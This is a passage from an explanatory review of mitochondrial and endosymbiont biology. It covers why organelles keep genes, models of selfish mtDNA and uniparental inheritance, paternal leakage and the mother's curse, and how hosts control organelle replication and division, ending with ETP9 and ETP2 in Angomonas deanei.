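Björkholm and colleagues also found direct evidence of misdelivery in 2015. They made human cells produce all 13 proteins in the cytosol, each with a strong mitochondrial targeting signal, but twelve went to the endoplasmic reticulum. The exception, Atp8, is the least troublesome of the set because it is relatively hydrophilic.

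A protein that reaches the mitochondrion may still get stuck or end up the wrong way round in the inner membrane. Botelho and colleagues studied how TIM23 sorts membrane-crossing stretches in yeast by replacing one stretch of a protein with others of varying hydrophobicity and recording how often TIM23 released each into the membrane. They used the results to calculate an energy value for each amino acid, from −0.20 kilocalories per mole for leucine, which is very hydrophobic, to +3.01 for arginine, which is very hydrophilic.

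Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues use these values to calculate an average for each stretch. They predict that TIM23 will release a stretch into the membrane if its average is below 0.54 and let it through to the matrix if the average is above 0.62. Between these limits, either can happen. They based the limits on only three known stretches, and other features, such as nearby electric charges, also affect the outcome. The averages can therefore help researchers choose which proteins to redesign, but they can't reliably predict where a stretch will end up.

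Hydrophobicity cannot be the whole explanation. Many lineages still have mitochondrial genes for ribosomal proteins, some of which are fairly hydrophilic. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* reports that even the genes for Cox1 and the equally hydrophobic cytochrome b have moved to the nucleus in some parasites, but Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues know of no species in which the whole Cox1 gene has moved. If the parasites are real exceptions, the move may have been possible because they hardly use their respiratory chains.

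### Local control

Another explanation is that a mitochondrion needs some genes inside it to regulate respiration. If electrons enter the respiratory chain faster than they leave it, some react with oxygen and produce harmful by-products. A mitochondrion with its own genes for central parts of the chain could respond by making more of whichever part is in short supply. A gene in the nucleus would respond more slowly and could not easily supply one mitochondrion without supplying the rest. Biologists call this the CoRR hypothesis, short for co-location for redox regulation, where "redox" refers to the transfer of electrons.

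CoRR predicts that mitochondria will keep a small, fairly constant set of genes for the respiratory chain, and that they can lose their DNA only when they stop using the chain. It also predicts that the state of the chain affects how active those genes are.

The second prediction has held up best. Mitochondria that use oxygen have kept their DNA, while some in organisms that live without oxygen have lost it. The single-celled *Nyctotherus ovalis* also lives without oxygen, but its hydrogen-producing mitochondria still have DNA that encodes parts of the respiratory chain. This is compatible with CoRR, which allows such mitochondria to lose their DNA but does not require it.

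The evidence for regulation is weaker. Chloroplasts have a known sensor that adjusts gene activity to the flow of electrons. In mitochondria, chemicals that add or remove electrons affect protein production, but researchers have not clearly identified the sensors. The mechanisms may differ even between mammals and yeast. Some supporters of CoRR now allow that each lineage evolved its own form of control, which fits the evidence better but makes the hypothesis harder to test.

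A species that respires with oxygen but has no mtDNA would count strongly against CoRR. Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues name one, the parasite *Amoebophrya ceratii*, citing a 2019 report. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* considers the only report of such a mitochondrion a probable error. A single disputed case is not enough to reject CoRR, though CoRR cannot explain why so many ribosomal genes stayed.

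### Genetic code, mutation and circumstance

In some lineages, gene transfer is harder because mitochondria and the nucleus use different genetic codes. Moving a gene to the nucleus can then produce false "stop" signals or change which amino acids the gene specifies. The RNA letters AUA, for example, specify methionine in human mitochondria and isoleucine in the rest of the cell. This difference might help to explain why transfers stopped in animals, but it does not explain why mitochondria in general still have genes, since many that use the standard code have kept large numbers of them.

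Mutation pressure instead pushes genes out of mtDNA, so it predicts fewer genes where mtDNA mutates fast. But the contrast between animals and flowering plants already makes it a poor explanation for which genes are leaving today.

García Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston combined these influences in a mathematical model. Mutation and the energy saved by having fewer gene copies favour moving genes to the nucleus, while hydrophobicity and the value of local control favour keeping them in the organelle. The model predicts that organisms in changeable environments will keep more organelle genes, because they have more use for local control.

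*Mitochondrial genomes revisited* finds this explanation useful for a given species but identifies lineages that do not fit it. Photosynthetic organisms experience large changes between day and night, yet relatives of *Chlamydomonas* have very few mitochondrial genes. *Blastocystis*, a parasite that lives without oxygen, has more than animals do. The review's own burst-upon-drift model would attribute much of this variation to chance in small ancient populations.

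### Moving the genes by hand

Researchers have tried to complete some of these transfers themselves, partly for medical reasons. A working gene in the nucleus might compensate for a faulty one in the mitochondrion. Mutations in mtDNA can cause diseases such as Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which damages sight.

Researchers have to rewrite the gene in the nuclear genetic code and add a targeting signal, which is often enough for water-soluble proteins. In 2005, Pineau and colleagues gave a tobacco relative a nuclear copy of a gene called *nad7*, and its mitochondria could again build the respiratory complex that needs the protein.

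Genes for membrane proteins are much harder to move to the nucleus. In yeast, moving the gene for Atp8 worked, and moving those for Cox2 and Atp9 worked after researchers made the proteins less hydrophobic, but moving the gene for cytochrome b failed. In human cells, nuclear copies of the Atp6 and Atp8 genes have sometimes made up for faulty mitochondrial ones, while attempts with six other genes, including those for Cox1 and cytochrome b, have failed.

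*Mitochondrial genomes revisited* adds that every gene researchers have moved successfully in yeast has also moved naturally in some lineage. Nieto-Panqueva and colleagues dispute one of these cases, because they know of no natural transfer of a working Atp8 gene. The overall pattern still supports hydrophobicity as a barrier. It provides little evidence for or against CoRR, because if the protein never arrives, researchers cannot tell how well the cell would have managed without local control. A better test would be a yeast strain in which a moved gene works under steady conditions. If the strain struggled when oxygen or food changed quickly, that would suggest the gene's location matters.

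### Whether the partners can separate

A merger can be permanent for only one of the partners. A mitochondrion cannot live independently because it lacks the genes for more than a thousand of the proteins it would need. The nitroplast has far more genes, but nobody has managed to grow it outside the alga.

The alga can live without its nitroplast, at least in the laboratory. Suzuki and colleagues grew a strain from a single *Braarudosphaera* cell isolated from seawater collected in Japan in 2015. The cells had the endosymbiont at first but lost it during cultivation and kept growing. The loss was apparently complete, since a search of the strain's RNA found traces of the nucleus and the plastids but none of UCYN-A. Another strain retained its endosymbiont for over a year, so losses may be fairly rare.

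The experiment by Suzuki and colleagues does not show that added nitrogen caused the alga to lose UCYN-A, although Sørensen and colleagues summarise it by saying that the alga can lose UCYN-A when it receives nitrogen compounds from outside. Suzuki and colleagues first grew the cells without nitrogen compounds, and the strain without UCYN-A later survived both with and without added nitrate. The alga probably cannot use nitrate, because they found no sign that it was using the genes needed to take up and convert nitrate.

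The alga does have transporters for ammonia. The cultures also contained other bacteria, and Suzuki and colleagues suggest that these supplied ammonia, either by releasing it into the water or by being eaten by the alga. The alga could apparently use these bacteria to replace its organelle's contribution. It is unknown how often that would work in the open ocean, where nitrogen is scarce.

The nitroplast depends on the alga for imported proteins, but importing them does not make the alga depend on the nitroplast. The alga needs the nitroplast only if no other source of nitrogen is available. With mitochondria, the host and the organelle usually depend on each other.

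A host can also replace one endosymbiont with another. About 20 million years ago, the ancestors of cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella*, which had lived in weevils for tens of millions of years, with another bacterium. The weevils use an antimicrobial protein called ColA to control the new bacterium's growth. Antibodies against ColA also bind to *Nardonella* in a related weevil, which suggests that the insects already used the protein on *Nardonella* before the replacement. If so, the host kept part of its means of control when it changed endosymbionts.

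Mitochondria are much harder to discard, because most eukaryotes depend on them for more than energy. Even mitochondria that have lost all their DNA usually remain in the cell. The host makes all their proteins but still needs the work they do.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has gone further and lost the organelle itself, some two billion years after the merger. It can survive without a mitochondrion because it gets its energy by breaking down food in the cytosol without oxygen, and because it has another way to make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many essential proteins contain. Mitochondria usually help to assemble these clusters, but *Monocercomonoides* uses a different system, which its ancestors acquired from bacteria.

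## Why mitochondria are usually inherited from one parent

A mitochondrion that cannot leave its cell can still compete with the other mitochondria there. Each cell has many copies of mtDNA, and a variant that multiplies faster than the others becomes more common, even if it harms the organism.

Heteroplasmy is the presence of more than one variant of mtDNA in the same cell or organism, and homoplasmy is the presence of only one. Mutation creates some heteroplasmy in almost everyone, and *A battle for transmission* (Klucnika and Ma, 2019) reports low levels of it in many tissues of healthy people. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, there could be far more, because a fertilised egg would often start with two types of mtDNA that had evolved separately for many generations.

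A selfish mtDNA variant replicates more than other variants in the same cell but harms the organism. Such variants are hard to find in nature, partly because a very harmful one dies out along with its carriers, but biologists have found them in wild fruit flies and nematode worms. In one strain of the fly *Drosophila subobscura*, about 80% of the mtDNA is missing a stretch of 5,000 letters, a loss that affects ten genes.

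Most animals and plants inherit their mitochondria only from the mother, whose egg is much larger than the father's sperm. But Camus and colleagues point out that inheritance from one parent is also common in single-celled species whose two sex cells are the same size. Size cannot explain the pattern in those species, so biologists have looked for an advantage in excluding one parent's mitochondria.

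### The argument from conflict

The explanation that dominated for over three decades starts from the fact that genes reach the next generation by different routes. In *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, Cosmides and Tooby (1981) grouped an organism's genes into sets in which whatever helps one gene spread also helps the rest. Nuclear genes form one set and maternally inherited mitochondrial genes another. A trait that helps one set spread can hinder the other.

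A cell copies its nuclear genes once before it divides, but mtDNA can multiply at any time, so one mtDNA variant can become more common relative to the others within the life of a single cell. Every variant still depends on the cell surviving and reproducing, which limits how much harm a successful variant can do, but faster replication remains an advantage.

Cosmides and Tooby expected competition between organelles to be most severe when two sex cells fuse, because the variants that win then will fill the whole new organism. In the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, whose sex cells are equal in size, chloroplast DNA from both parents breaks down after fusion, though one parent's seems to break down faster. Cosmides and Tooby saw this as the two parents' organelles destroying each other. This destruction harms the nuclear genes, which need a cell with working organelles. A nuclear gene that ends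 the conflict early by eliminating one parent's organelles should therefore spread.

In 1977 Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which the other genes would neutralise any gene that acted against their common interest. Cosmides and Tooby replied that nothing guarantees a suitable counter-mutation for every harmful mutation, and that a virus with very few genes can take over a cell. Their reply makes selfish mtDNA plausible, but it does not establish that selfish mtDNA was common enough to change how organisms inherit mitochondria.

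*Sex, Sexes and Selfish Elements* recalls how Hurst and Bill Hamilton extended the argument in 1992. If both parents transmit organelles, those that attack others can spread, which favours a nuclear gene that enforces uniparental inheritance. Once some sex cells carry such a gene and others do not, selection for fusing with the right kind could then produce two mating types, the equivalent of sexes in species with sex cells of equal size. Hurst found support in ciliates and fungi that do not let their cell contents mix, since these often have many mating types. Hoekstra had already considered a very similar idea and dismissed it.

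### How much harm a selfish variant can do

Suppose a selfish variant reduces its carriers' fitness by 30% in a population of steady size. An organism without the variant has two surviving offspring on average, because every offspring has two parents. A carrier has 1.4 (2 × 0.7). If both parents transmit mitochondria and the variant reaches all of a carrier's offspring, the number of carriers multiplies by 1.4 each generation, making them 29 times as common after ten generations.

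If only mothers transmit mitochondria, male carriers do not pass the variant on. Carriers then average 0.7 offspring with the variant across both sexes, so after ten generations their number falls to less than 3% of the original.

For any cost s, the variant spreads under two-parent inheritance if

2(1 − s) > 1, which means s < ½

It can therefore spread even if it reduces its carriers' fitness by almost half. Under one-parent inheritance it multiplies by 1 − s, so any reduction in fitness makes it decline.

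The calculation assumes that carriers are rare and mate at random, so their partners almost never carry the variant. It also assumes that the variant reaches every offspring, which requires a strong replication advantage. If it reached only 70% of them, it would multiply by 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 and slowly disappear, even with both parents transmitting. Finally, the calculation assumes that the variant harms every carrier equally, however many copies the carrier has.

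As the variant becomes common, carriers increasingly mate with each other and its spread slows. But a variant that reduces fitness by less than half still reaches the whole population, lowering average fitness to 1 − s, or 0.7 in the example. *Population genetic aspects of deleterious cytoplasmic genomes* (Hastings, 1992) uses an average fitness of 0.5 as the threshold below which a population with uniparental inheritance would be fitter, even though uniparental inheritance has a twofold disadvantage of its own. A single variant spreading this way cannot lower average fitness below 0.5, but two in succession, each reducing fitness by 30%, would lower it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

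Harm to the population is not enough to make a nuclear gene for uniparental inheritance spread. The gene also has to arise after a selfish mitochondrial variant has appeared but before everyone carries it. If the gene arises earlier, there is no selfish variant to exclude, and if it arises later, excluding one parent's mitochondria doesn't help because both parents' are equally bad.

### Explanations that do not need selfish mtDNA

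Uniparental inheritance might help selection remove ordinary harmful mutations. For example, two parents might have 50 mitochondria each, with 10 faulty in one parent and 30 in the other. If their offspring inherit an even mixture, each has about 20 faulty mitochondria. If each offspring inherits from only one parent, which can be either of them, some have 10 and others have 30.

Cells usually tolerate a few faulty mitochondria, but each additional one does more harm. Modellers often represent this by setting fitness at 1 − (m/M)², where m is the number of faulty mitochondria and M is the total. If each cell has 50 mitochondria, mixed offspring with 20 faulty ones have a fitness of 0.84. Unmixed offspring have either 10 or 30 faulty ones, giving them a fitness of 0.96 or 0.64. Their average is 0.80, so uniparental inheritance lowers fitness at first. But the offspring with 10 faulty mitochondria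 survive more often than those with 30, so the unmixed survivors have an average of 18, compared with 20 in the mixed group. Over several generations, this difference can build up and outweigh the initial loss.

Another explanation is that offspring that inherit all their mitochondria from one parent are more likely to keep combinations of nuclear and mitochondrial genes that have evolved to match. The match matters because both sets of genes encode parts of the respiratory chain, and those parts have to work together.

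Heteroplasmy may also be harmful in itself. Two types of mtDNA might each work well alone but badly in the same cell, perhaps because the proteins they encode do not fit together in one respiratory chain. Uniparental inheritance would then be useful even if neither type was selfish or faulty.

### Does the advantage last as the trait spreads?

In *Dynamics of mitochondrial inheritance in the evolution of binary mating types*, Hadjivasiliou, Lane and colleagues (2013) modelled selfish variants, harmful mutations and the matching of genes together. In the basic version, each single-celled organism has 50 mitochondria, each with a 1% chance of mutating per generation. They introduced a nuclear gene variant, A, into a population in which both parents passed on mitochondria. When a sex cell with A fuses with one that lacks it, only the mitochondria from the A cell survive. When two A cells fuse,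 both pass on their mitochondria.

A did slightly worse for about five generations, as in the example with 10 and 30 faulty mitochondria, and then began to spread. It usually stopped spreading at a frequency of 10–20%. When 10% of cells carry A, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of fusions are between a cell with A and a cell without it, so most offspring still inherited mitochondria from both parents.

Gene A stopped spreading because cells without it also gained its benefit. An offspring of an A cell and an ordinary one inherits the healthier mitochondria of the A line. When it reproduces, only half of its sex cells carry A, but all of them carry those mitochondria. As A becomes more common, more ordinary cells gain healthier mitochondria this way, and A's relative advantage shrinks. Fusions between two A cells also become more frequent and bring back mixing, but the advantage shrank even in a version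 of the model where those fusions passed on mitochondria from only one parent.

Selfish variants made A more common, and A's frequency reached one half when their replication advantage was large enough. Uniparental inheritance became universal only if the population already had two mating types and A was tightly linked to one of them. It also required either a strongly selfish variant or very many mitochondria with a very high mutation rate, such as 100 mitochondria, each with a 10% chance of mutation. The matching of nuclear and mitochondrial genes never raised A's frequency to one half.

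Hadjivasiliou and colleagues therefore doubt Hurst and Hamilton's proposal that uniparental inheritance created mating types. They attribute the earlier result to the assumption that selfish mitochondria reduce a cell's fitness by a fixed amount, however many the cell contains. The 30% example relies on the same assumption, so it is reasonable for judging whether a variant can invade, but poor for predicting how far a gene for uniparental inheritance will spread.

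Christie, Schaerf and Beekman (2015), in *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*, reached a very different result by assuming that mixing mtDNA types itself lowers a cell's fitness. In their main example, a cell with equal amounts of two types loses 20% of its fitness, while a cell with only one type, whichever it is, loses none. The population begins with two mating types, and a gene for uniparental inheritance appears in one of them. The gene took over completely in every case they tested with otherwise harmless mutations, even when a mitochondrion mutated only once in ten billion generations.

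In this model, the advantage of uniparental inheritance grows as the gene for it spreads. Lines with uniparental inheritance soon contain a single type of mtDNA, but the type differs between lines. Their descendants carry these types into matings where both parents still transmit mitochondria, and the offspring of those matings come to carry a greater mix of mtDNA and become less fit. In the model by Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, by contrast, uniparental inheritance supplies the rest of the population with healthier mitochondria.

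The takeover is slow, however. In one run with a mutation rate of one in 10,000, about 1,350 generations passed before sex cells of the other mating type began to appear with only the mutant type. The gene's advantage is so small at first that chance would often eliminate the gene, but the model leaves this out because it assumes an infinite population. If two sex cells with the gene can fuse and both transmit mitochondria, uniparental inheritance never accounts for more than half of matings.

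### Evidence from yeast, flies and mice

Baker's yeast is the best-known organism with frequent selfish mutations. Its "petite" mutants, named for their small colonies, have mitochondria that cannot respire. Christie and colleagues say these selfish mitochondria can arise at a rate of 1% per generation, and they know of no other organism with a rate this high. They add that in the model by Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, selfish conflict can make uniparental inheritance universal only if mutations are this frequent. This result also requires at least 50 mitochondria per cell, but yeast has fewer than 20 when its sex cells fuse.

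Petite mutants thus support the premise that selfish mtDNA exists, but yeast fits the conclusion less well because it regularly inherits mitochondria from both parents. Yeast may not need uniparental inheritance to separate the two parents' mitochondria. A fertilised yeast cell has few mitochondria and divides repeatedly, so some of its descendants soon end up with only one parent's type by chance. The separation is usually complete within twenty generations, and up to half of fertilised cells may produce unmixed cells at the first division.

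Fly experiments show that mixing two mitochondrial lineages can let a harmful one spread. Researchers studied a mutant mtDNA in flies, which cannot survive at warm temperatures with only this mtDNA. When they combined it with closely related normal mtDNA, the mutant gradually disappeared. When they combined it with more distantly related mtDNA that also worked normally, the mutant rose from about 20% of the mtDNA to 90% within four generations, and most of the fly lines died out.

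A few lines survived because the two types had recombined. The new mtDNA had a working copy of the damaged gene and the mutant's non-coding region, where replication begins. Klucnika and Ma report that this region probably gave the mutant its advantage. The experiment confirms that the better replicator can take over even when it kills its host. But because researchers created the mixture, the experiment does not show how often early eukaryotes faced the same danger.

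The main evidence that mixing mtDNA is itself harmful comes from mice. Researchers compared mice that had the same nuclear genes but carried either or both of two normal mtDNA types, NZB and 129S6. Mice with either type alone were healthy, but those with both were less active, ate less, had impaired respiration and a stronger stress response, and did worse on cognitive tests.

This only partly supports the model by Christie and colleagues. The two mouse types came from different lineages, whereas the model assumes that mutations from a single generation already make a mixture harmful. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how different two types must be for mixing to cause harm, or whether it affects other organisms as it does mice. The low-level heteroplasmy in healthy people suggests that small differences often do little harm, though in the model even a tiny harm is enough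 to favor inheritance from one parent.

Researchers have not settled on a single explanation. Selection against heteroplasmy requires the least extreme mutation rates, but it depends most heavily on an effect measured in few species. The explanations are compatible, since a gene that excludes one parent's mitochondria could provide several of these benefits at once.

### Keeping the father's mitochondria out

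Species exclude paternal mitochondria at different stages. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* breaks down the mitochondrial DNA in developing sperm. In some tunicates, a group of marine animals, the sperm's mitochondria cannot enter the egg. Cattle and primates label the sperm's mitochondria with the small protein ubiquitin, and the egg destroys the labelled mitochondria after fertilisation. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fertilised egg digests the sperm's mitochondria with help from an enzyme that the father's cells produce.

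*Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* (Collier, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that excluding paternal mitochondria works best when it happens early. Mitochondria that survive in the sperm may still be stopped at fertilisation or destroyed afterwards, but if the last stage fails, the offspring inherits them. Biologists call this paternal leakage.

In *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017) suggest that the methods vary because the two parents do not gain from the same result. In their model, a fertilised cell receives πM mitochondria from the father and (2 − π)M from the mother, where M is the number in an ordinary cell. Leakage, π, can evolve anywhere from 0 (strict maternal inheritance) to 1 (equal contributions from both parents).

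Strict maternal inheritance was stable when the mother's nuclear genes controlled paternal leakage. Equal contributions from both parents were also stable in that case, unless the mutation rate was high. When the father's genes controlled leakage, it usually settled between 0 and 1.

The difference depends on how long a nuclear gene stays with the same mitochondria. In the example with 10 and 30 faulty mitochondria, mixing gave the next generation a higher average fitness, and the benefit of not mixing came later. A gene gains from not mixing only if it is still with the improved mitochondria by then. Suppose π is 0.2, so that a tenth of the mitochondria come from the father. After five generations, 0.9⁵ or 59% of the mitochondria alongside a nuclear gene still descend from those it started with if it was passed down only through mothers, compared with 0.1⁵ or 0.001% if it was passed down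 only through fathers. Selection on the father's genes therefore favours some mixing for its immediate benefit.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that each parent's genes can evolve to undo the other's control, which would explain why new methods of exclusion keep appearing. Collier and colleagues' proposal implies that exclusion during sperm formation should be the most reliable method. Radzvilavicius and colleagues' account instead predicts that this method should evolve to let some of the father's mitochondria through, because the father controls it. Comparing leakage in species that exclude mitochondria early and late could help to decide between the two views, though many species use more than one method.

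### When both parents contribute

According to Camus and colleagues, most species show some paternal leakage if researchers sample them carefully enough. Leakage is especially common in crosses between species or distant populations, perhaps because the mother's system does not recognise the father's mitochondria. Occasional leakage allows mtDNA from the two parents to recombine, which may slow the build-up of harmful mutations. In some plant hybrids, the mother's plastids do not work with the new combination of nuclear genes, and leakage of the father's plastids rescues the plant.

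Species that regularly depart from maternal inheritance often still avoid lasting heteroplasmy, a mix of organelle types in the same cell. Cucumbers and bananas inherit mitochondria from the father and chloroplasts from the mother. Male blue mussels inherit mitochondria from both parents, but the mother's type is mostly in the body and the father's in the reproductive organs, so the sperm carry only the father's. Geraniums can inherit organelles from both parents, but the two types soon separate into different cells, as they do in yeast.

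When Christie and colleagues added this kind of separation to their model, two-parent inheritance could persist only if cells had very few mitochondria, such as four, and divided many times before selection acted on them. They take these narrow conditions as the reason two-parent inheritance is rare. The exceptions fit well with the idea that mixing mtDNA types is harmful, but they also fit the conflict theory, because selfish mtDNA has nothing to displace in a cell with only one type.

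### A new conflict over males

Maternal inheritance creates another conflict, because a male's mitochondria have no descendants in the next generation. Selection on mtDNA therefore acts almost entirely through females. Under strict maternal inheritance, selection does not remove a variant that lowers male fitness by 30% but doesn't affect females. A variant that raises female fitness by 1% spreads even if it makes every male sterile.

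Biologists call this the mother's curse. Klucnika and Ma cite cases in *Drosophila* and in a human population in Canada. Males have some protection if they mate with their sisters or help them reproduce. A mitochondrial variant that harms these males can also reduce its own spread, because their sisters carry it too.

The conflict is easiest to see in plants that produce both seeds and pollen. Where mitochondria pass only through seeds, pollen does not spread mtDNA. Some mitochondrial variants stop a plant from making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. If the plant then puts the saved resources into seeds, it passes the variant to more offspring.

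Suppose a male-sterile plant makes 20% more seeds than an ordinary one. It passes on 1.2 times as many copies of its mtDNA, which is inherited through seeds. Nuclear genes normally spread equally through seeds and pollen, but this plant makes no usable pollen, so it passes on only 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 times as many copies of them. Any increase in seeds therefore benefits the mitochondrial variant, but the number of seeds must more than double to benefit the nuclear genes.

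Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production in plants with the sterilising mtDNA. These restorer genes often work against only some kinds of sterility. A new sterilising variant can spread until a matching restorer becomes common. Several variants and restorers can persist within one species, and the share of male-sterile plants differs between populations.

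## How the host controls the replication of its organelles

Restorer genes counter a mitochondrial variant only after it has begun to spread. The nucleus also has more basic control over mitochondria, because nuclear genes encode the proteins that mitochondria need to multiply. A host can control the copying of an organelle's DNA, the division of the organelle, the number of organelles and DNA copies in a cell, and the destruction of defective organelles. These processes use largely different proteins, so a host can control one strongly and another weakly.

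### Copying the DNA

Nuclear genes encode the proteins that copy human mtDNA, and the cell imports these proteins into the mitochondrion. None of the 13 proteins that mtDNA itself encodes helps to copy it.

Human mtDNA is a ring of two strands, about 16,500 letters long. Copying starts at a fixed place called an origin, where the enzyme POLRMT makes a short piece of RNA from which the new strand can grow. A ring-shaped protein called Twinkle separates the two old strands. Another protein coats the exposed single strand, and DNA polymerase gamma builds the new one, removing wrong letters as it goes. According to *Mitochondrial DNA homeostasis*, the machinery copies only one strand at first. The other strand has its own origin.

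*Structural and single-molecule insights into the core human mitochondrial DNA replisome* describes Twinkle as the only helicase, or strand-separating enzyme, used to copy mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA), and links mutations in the Twinkle gene to diseases in which cells run short of mtDNA. *Mitochondrial DNA Replication and Disease* notes that Twinkle resembles a protein from T7, a virus that infects bacteria. Some of the replication machinery may therefore have come from somewhere other than the mitochondrion's ancestor.

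The nuclear-encoded protein TFAM packs mtDNA into compact bodies called nucleoids and affects how often the cell copies and reads the DNA. The amount of TFAM also affects the amount of mtDNA. The review *Mitochondrial DNA* reports that mtDNA falls by about half in animals with one working copy of the TFAM gene instead of two.

No mtDNA can replicate without these nuclear proteins, but they will copy a molecule that has lost genes the cell needs, as long as its replication origins still work. The host therefore has much more control over whether mtDNA replicates than over which variant does.

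### Dividing the organelle

In bacteria, a protein called FtsZ forms a ring beneath the inner membrane, where other proteins gather to build a wall between the two halves of the cell. Animal mitochondria divide when dynamin-related proteins, which nuclear genes encode, form a ring around the outside and tighten until the mitochondrion splits. *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9* (Maurya, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) explains that plastids have both an FtsZ ring inside and a dynamin ring outside, and that proteins in the membranes connect the two rings so that they tighten together.

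Blocking the division of mitochondria does not necessarily stop the copying of their DNA. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* (Gitschlag, Tate and Patel, 2020) reports that nematode worms lacking the dynamin-related protein DRP-1, which helps mitochondria divide, had more mtDNA than usual when their hormone signals were normal. One possible reason is that cells often split off a piece of a mitochondrion before destroying that piece, so blocking division also slows destruction.

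When mitochondria fuse, a genetic fault can be hidden because a mitochondrion with faulty mtDNA gains proteins made from intact mtDNA. Division can expose the fault again. Klucnika and Ma report that mitochondria in fly ovaries divide more often before they copy their DNA, so each probably contains only a few copies. Copying then slows in mitochondria that work badly. This helps explain how flies eliminate the heat-sensitive mutant mtDNA when it competes with a closely related normal type. Researchers do not yet know how the cell links copying to performance.

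### Setting the number

A cell's mtDNA content depends partly on how much energy its tissue needs. *Disruption of mitochondrial DNA integrity in cardiomyocyte injury upon ischemia/reperfusion* gives about 6,970 copies per cell in human heart muscle and 3,650 in skeletal muscle. In mice, heart cells have 3,956 copies and spleen cells have 251.

The number of mtDNA copies in a cell also changes greatly between generations. Human egg cells contain an average of 1.22 million. Primordial germ cells, which form in the embryo and later give rise to its eggs or sperm, average only 1,425. Biologists call this reduction the germline bottleneck. Nematodes reduce the number in an unusual way. Their primordial germ cells push much of their mitochondrial content into lobes, which neighbouring cells remove and digest.

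A bottleneck makes germ cells differ from each other by chance. Suppose 20% of a mother's mtDNA is faulty, and each germ cell receives a random sample of n copies. The typical deviation from 20% is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With 1,425 copies, the deviation in the proportion of faulty mtDNA is about 1 percentage point. If cells receive whole mitochondria with five identical copies each, there are only 285 independent units, and the deviation is about 2.4 points. A single random draw of this size therefore changes the proportion very little. Larger changes require repeated draws over many cell divisions, or some copies replicating much more than others. Klucnika and Ma describe evidence that unequal replication or distribution contributes to the bottleneck.

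Differences between germ cells make it easier for selection to remove faulty mtDNA. Uniparental inheritance has a similar effect because it keeps two parents' mitochondria apart. Cells with the most faulty copies are less likely to survive and multiply. In human embryos, mutations that alter proteins become rarer as primordial germ cells develop, which suggests that such selection occurs. But many studies of human populations have found only random change. In one experiment with mice, mutations in protein-coding genes tended to disappear over the generations, while mutations in transfer RNA genes persisted, even though many could cause disease.

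### Destroying defective mitochondria

In mitophagy, a cell encloses a damaged mitochondrion in a membrane and digests it. The best-known form depends on two nuclear-encoded proteins, PINK1 and Parkin. A healthy mitochondrion imports PINK1 and breaks it down. A mitochondrion that cannot maintain the voltage across its inner membrane cannot import PINK1 properly, so PINK1 builds up on its surface. Parkin then attaches small protein labels to the surface, which the cell's digestive machinery recognises.

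Mitophagy can remove harmful mtDNA variants. In fly flight muscle containing both normal mtDNA and a version with a deletion, extra PINK1 or Parkin reduced the share of mtDNA with the deletion. Lowering the level of mitofusin, a protein that lets fragments of mitochondria fuse again, had the same effect, which fits the idea that fusion hides faulty mitochondria from mitophagy.

Other experiments found no such effect. Flies eliminated the heat-sensitive mutant from their germline without Parkin. Removing Parkin from mice that accumulate mtDNA mutations did not change the number of mutations, though it impaired their mitochondria. Mitophagy responds to how well a mitochondrion works, so it will not remove a faulty mtDNA molecule if other copies in the same mitochondrion compensate for it.

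### How *Angomonas deanei* gained control of its bacterium

Mitochondria came under host control too long ago for biologists to follow the steps. *Angomonas deanei*, the single-celled insect parasite whose bacterium imports a few host proteins, is better to study because its ancestors acquired the bacterium only 40 to 120 million years ago.

Each cell contains exactly one bacterium and passes one to each daughter cell. *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division*, which uses the parasite's earlier name, reports that the bacterium divides first. The cell's mtDNA, which lies in a single dense mass, separates next, and the nucleus divides last.

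The bacterium has lost most of the genes needed for division, but it still makes FtsZ. The host supplies a dynamin-like protein, ETP9, which forms a ring around the bacterium where it will split. This arrangement resembles the double ring that divides plastids. ETP9 probably arose when the host duplicated a gene for a protein that helps mitochondria divide. The host seems to have adapted machinery it already used on mitochondria, which were once bacteria themselves, to divide this bacterium.

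Maurya, Nowack and colleagues (2025) tried to delete both copies of the ETP9 gene but could not obtain living cells without it. When they reduced production of the ETP9 protein, the FtsZ rings still formed, but the bacteria grew into long threads without dividing. Eva Nowack suggests in an idw news release (2025) that this mechanism might one day help researchers build artificial endosymbionts that the nucleus controls.

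Maurya and colleagues then studied ETP2, another host protein found at the division site. They managed to disrupt both copies of its gene in one line of cells, and examined 425 of them:

| State of the cell | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| One bacterium of normal shape | 45% |
| A long, undivided bacterium in a distorted cell | 32% |
| No bacterium | 20% |
| Two almost separate daughter cells joined by an undivided bacterium | 3% |

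The line also grew more slowly than normal. Reducing ETP2 production by another method again left the bacteria undivided and the cells distorted. The same treatments did not change the shape of cells from a strain without the bacterium, so ETP2 seems to act only on the bacterium. Reducing tubulin, a protein of the cell's skeleton, also deformed the host cells, but their bacteria still divided. The host's poor health alone therefore does not explain why the bacteria failed to divide when ETP2 was reduced.

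Maurya and colleagues worked out the order in which the proteins act. Without ETP2, FtsZ still gathered at places along the bacterium, but ETP9 scattered into spots instead of forming its usual ring. ETP2 still formed rings without ETP9, so ETP2 helps bring ETP9 to the division site. ETP2 may not be strictly necessary, since almost half of the cells with the disrupted gene looked normal, but these cells could still make a shortened ETP2 that may have worked a little. Nobody knows what brings ETP2 to the site.

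The host evidently acquired this machinery in stages. All three groups of related parasites that carry such bacteria have a version of ETP9, but their closest relatives without bacteria do not. Only two of the groups have ETP2. In the third, ETP9 has changed so much that it may no longer form the usual ring, so those hosts may control division differently.

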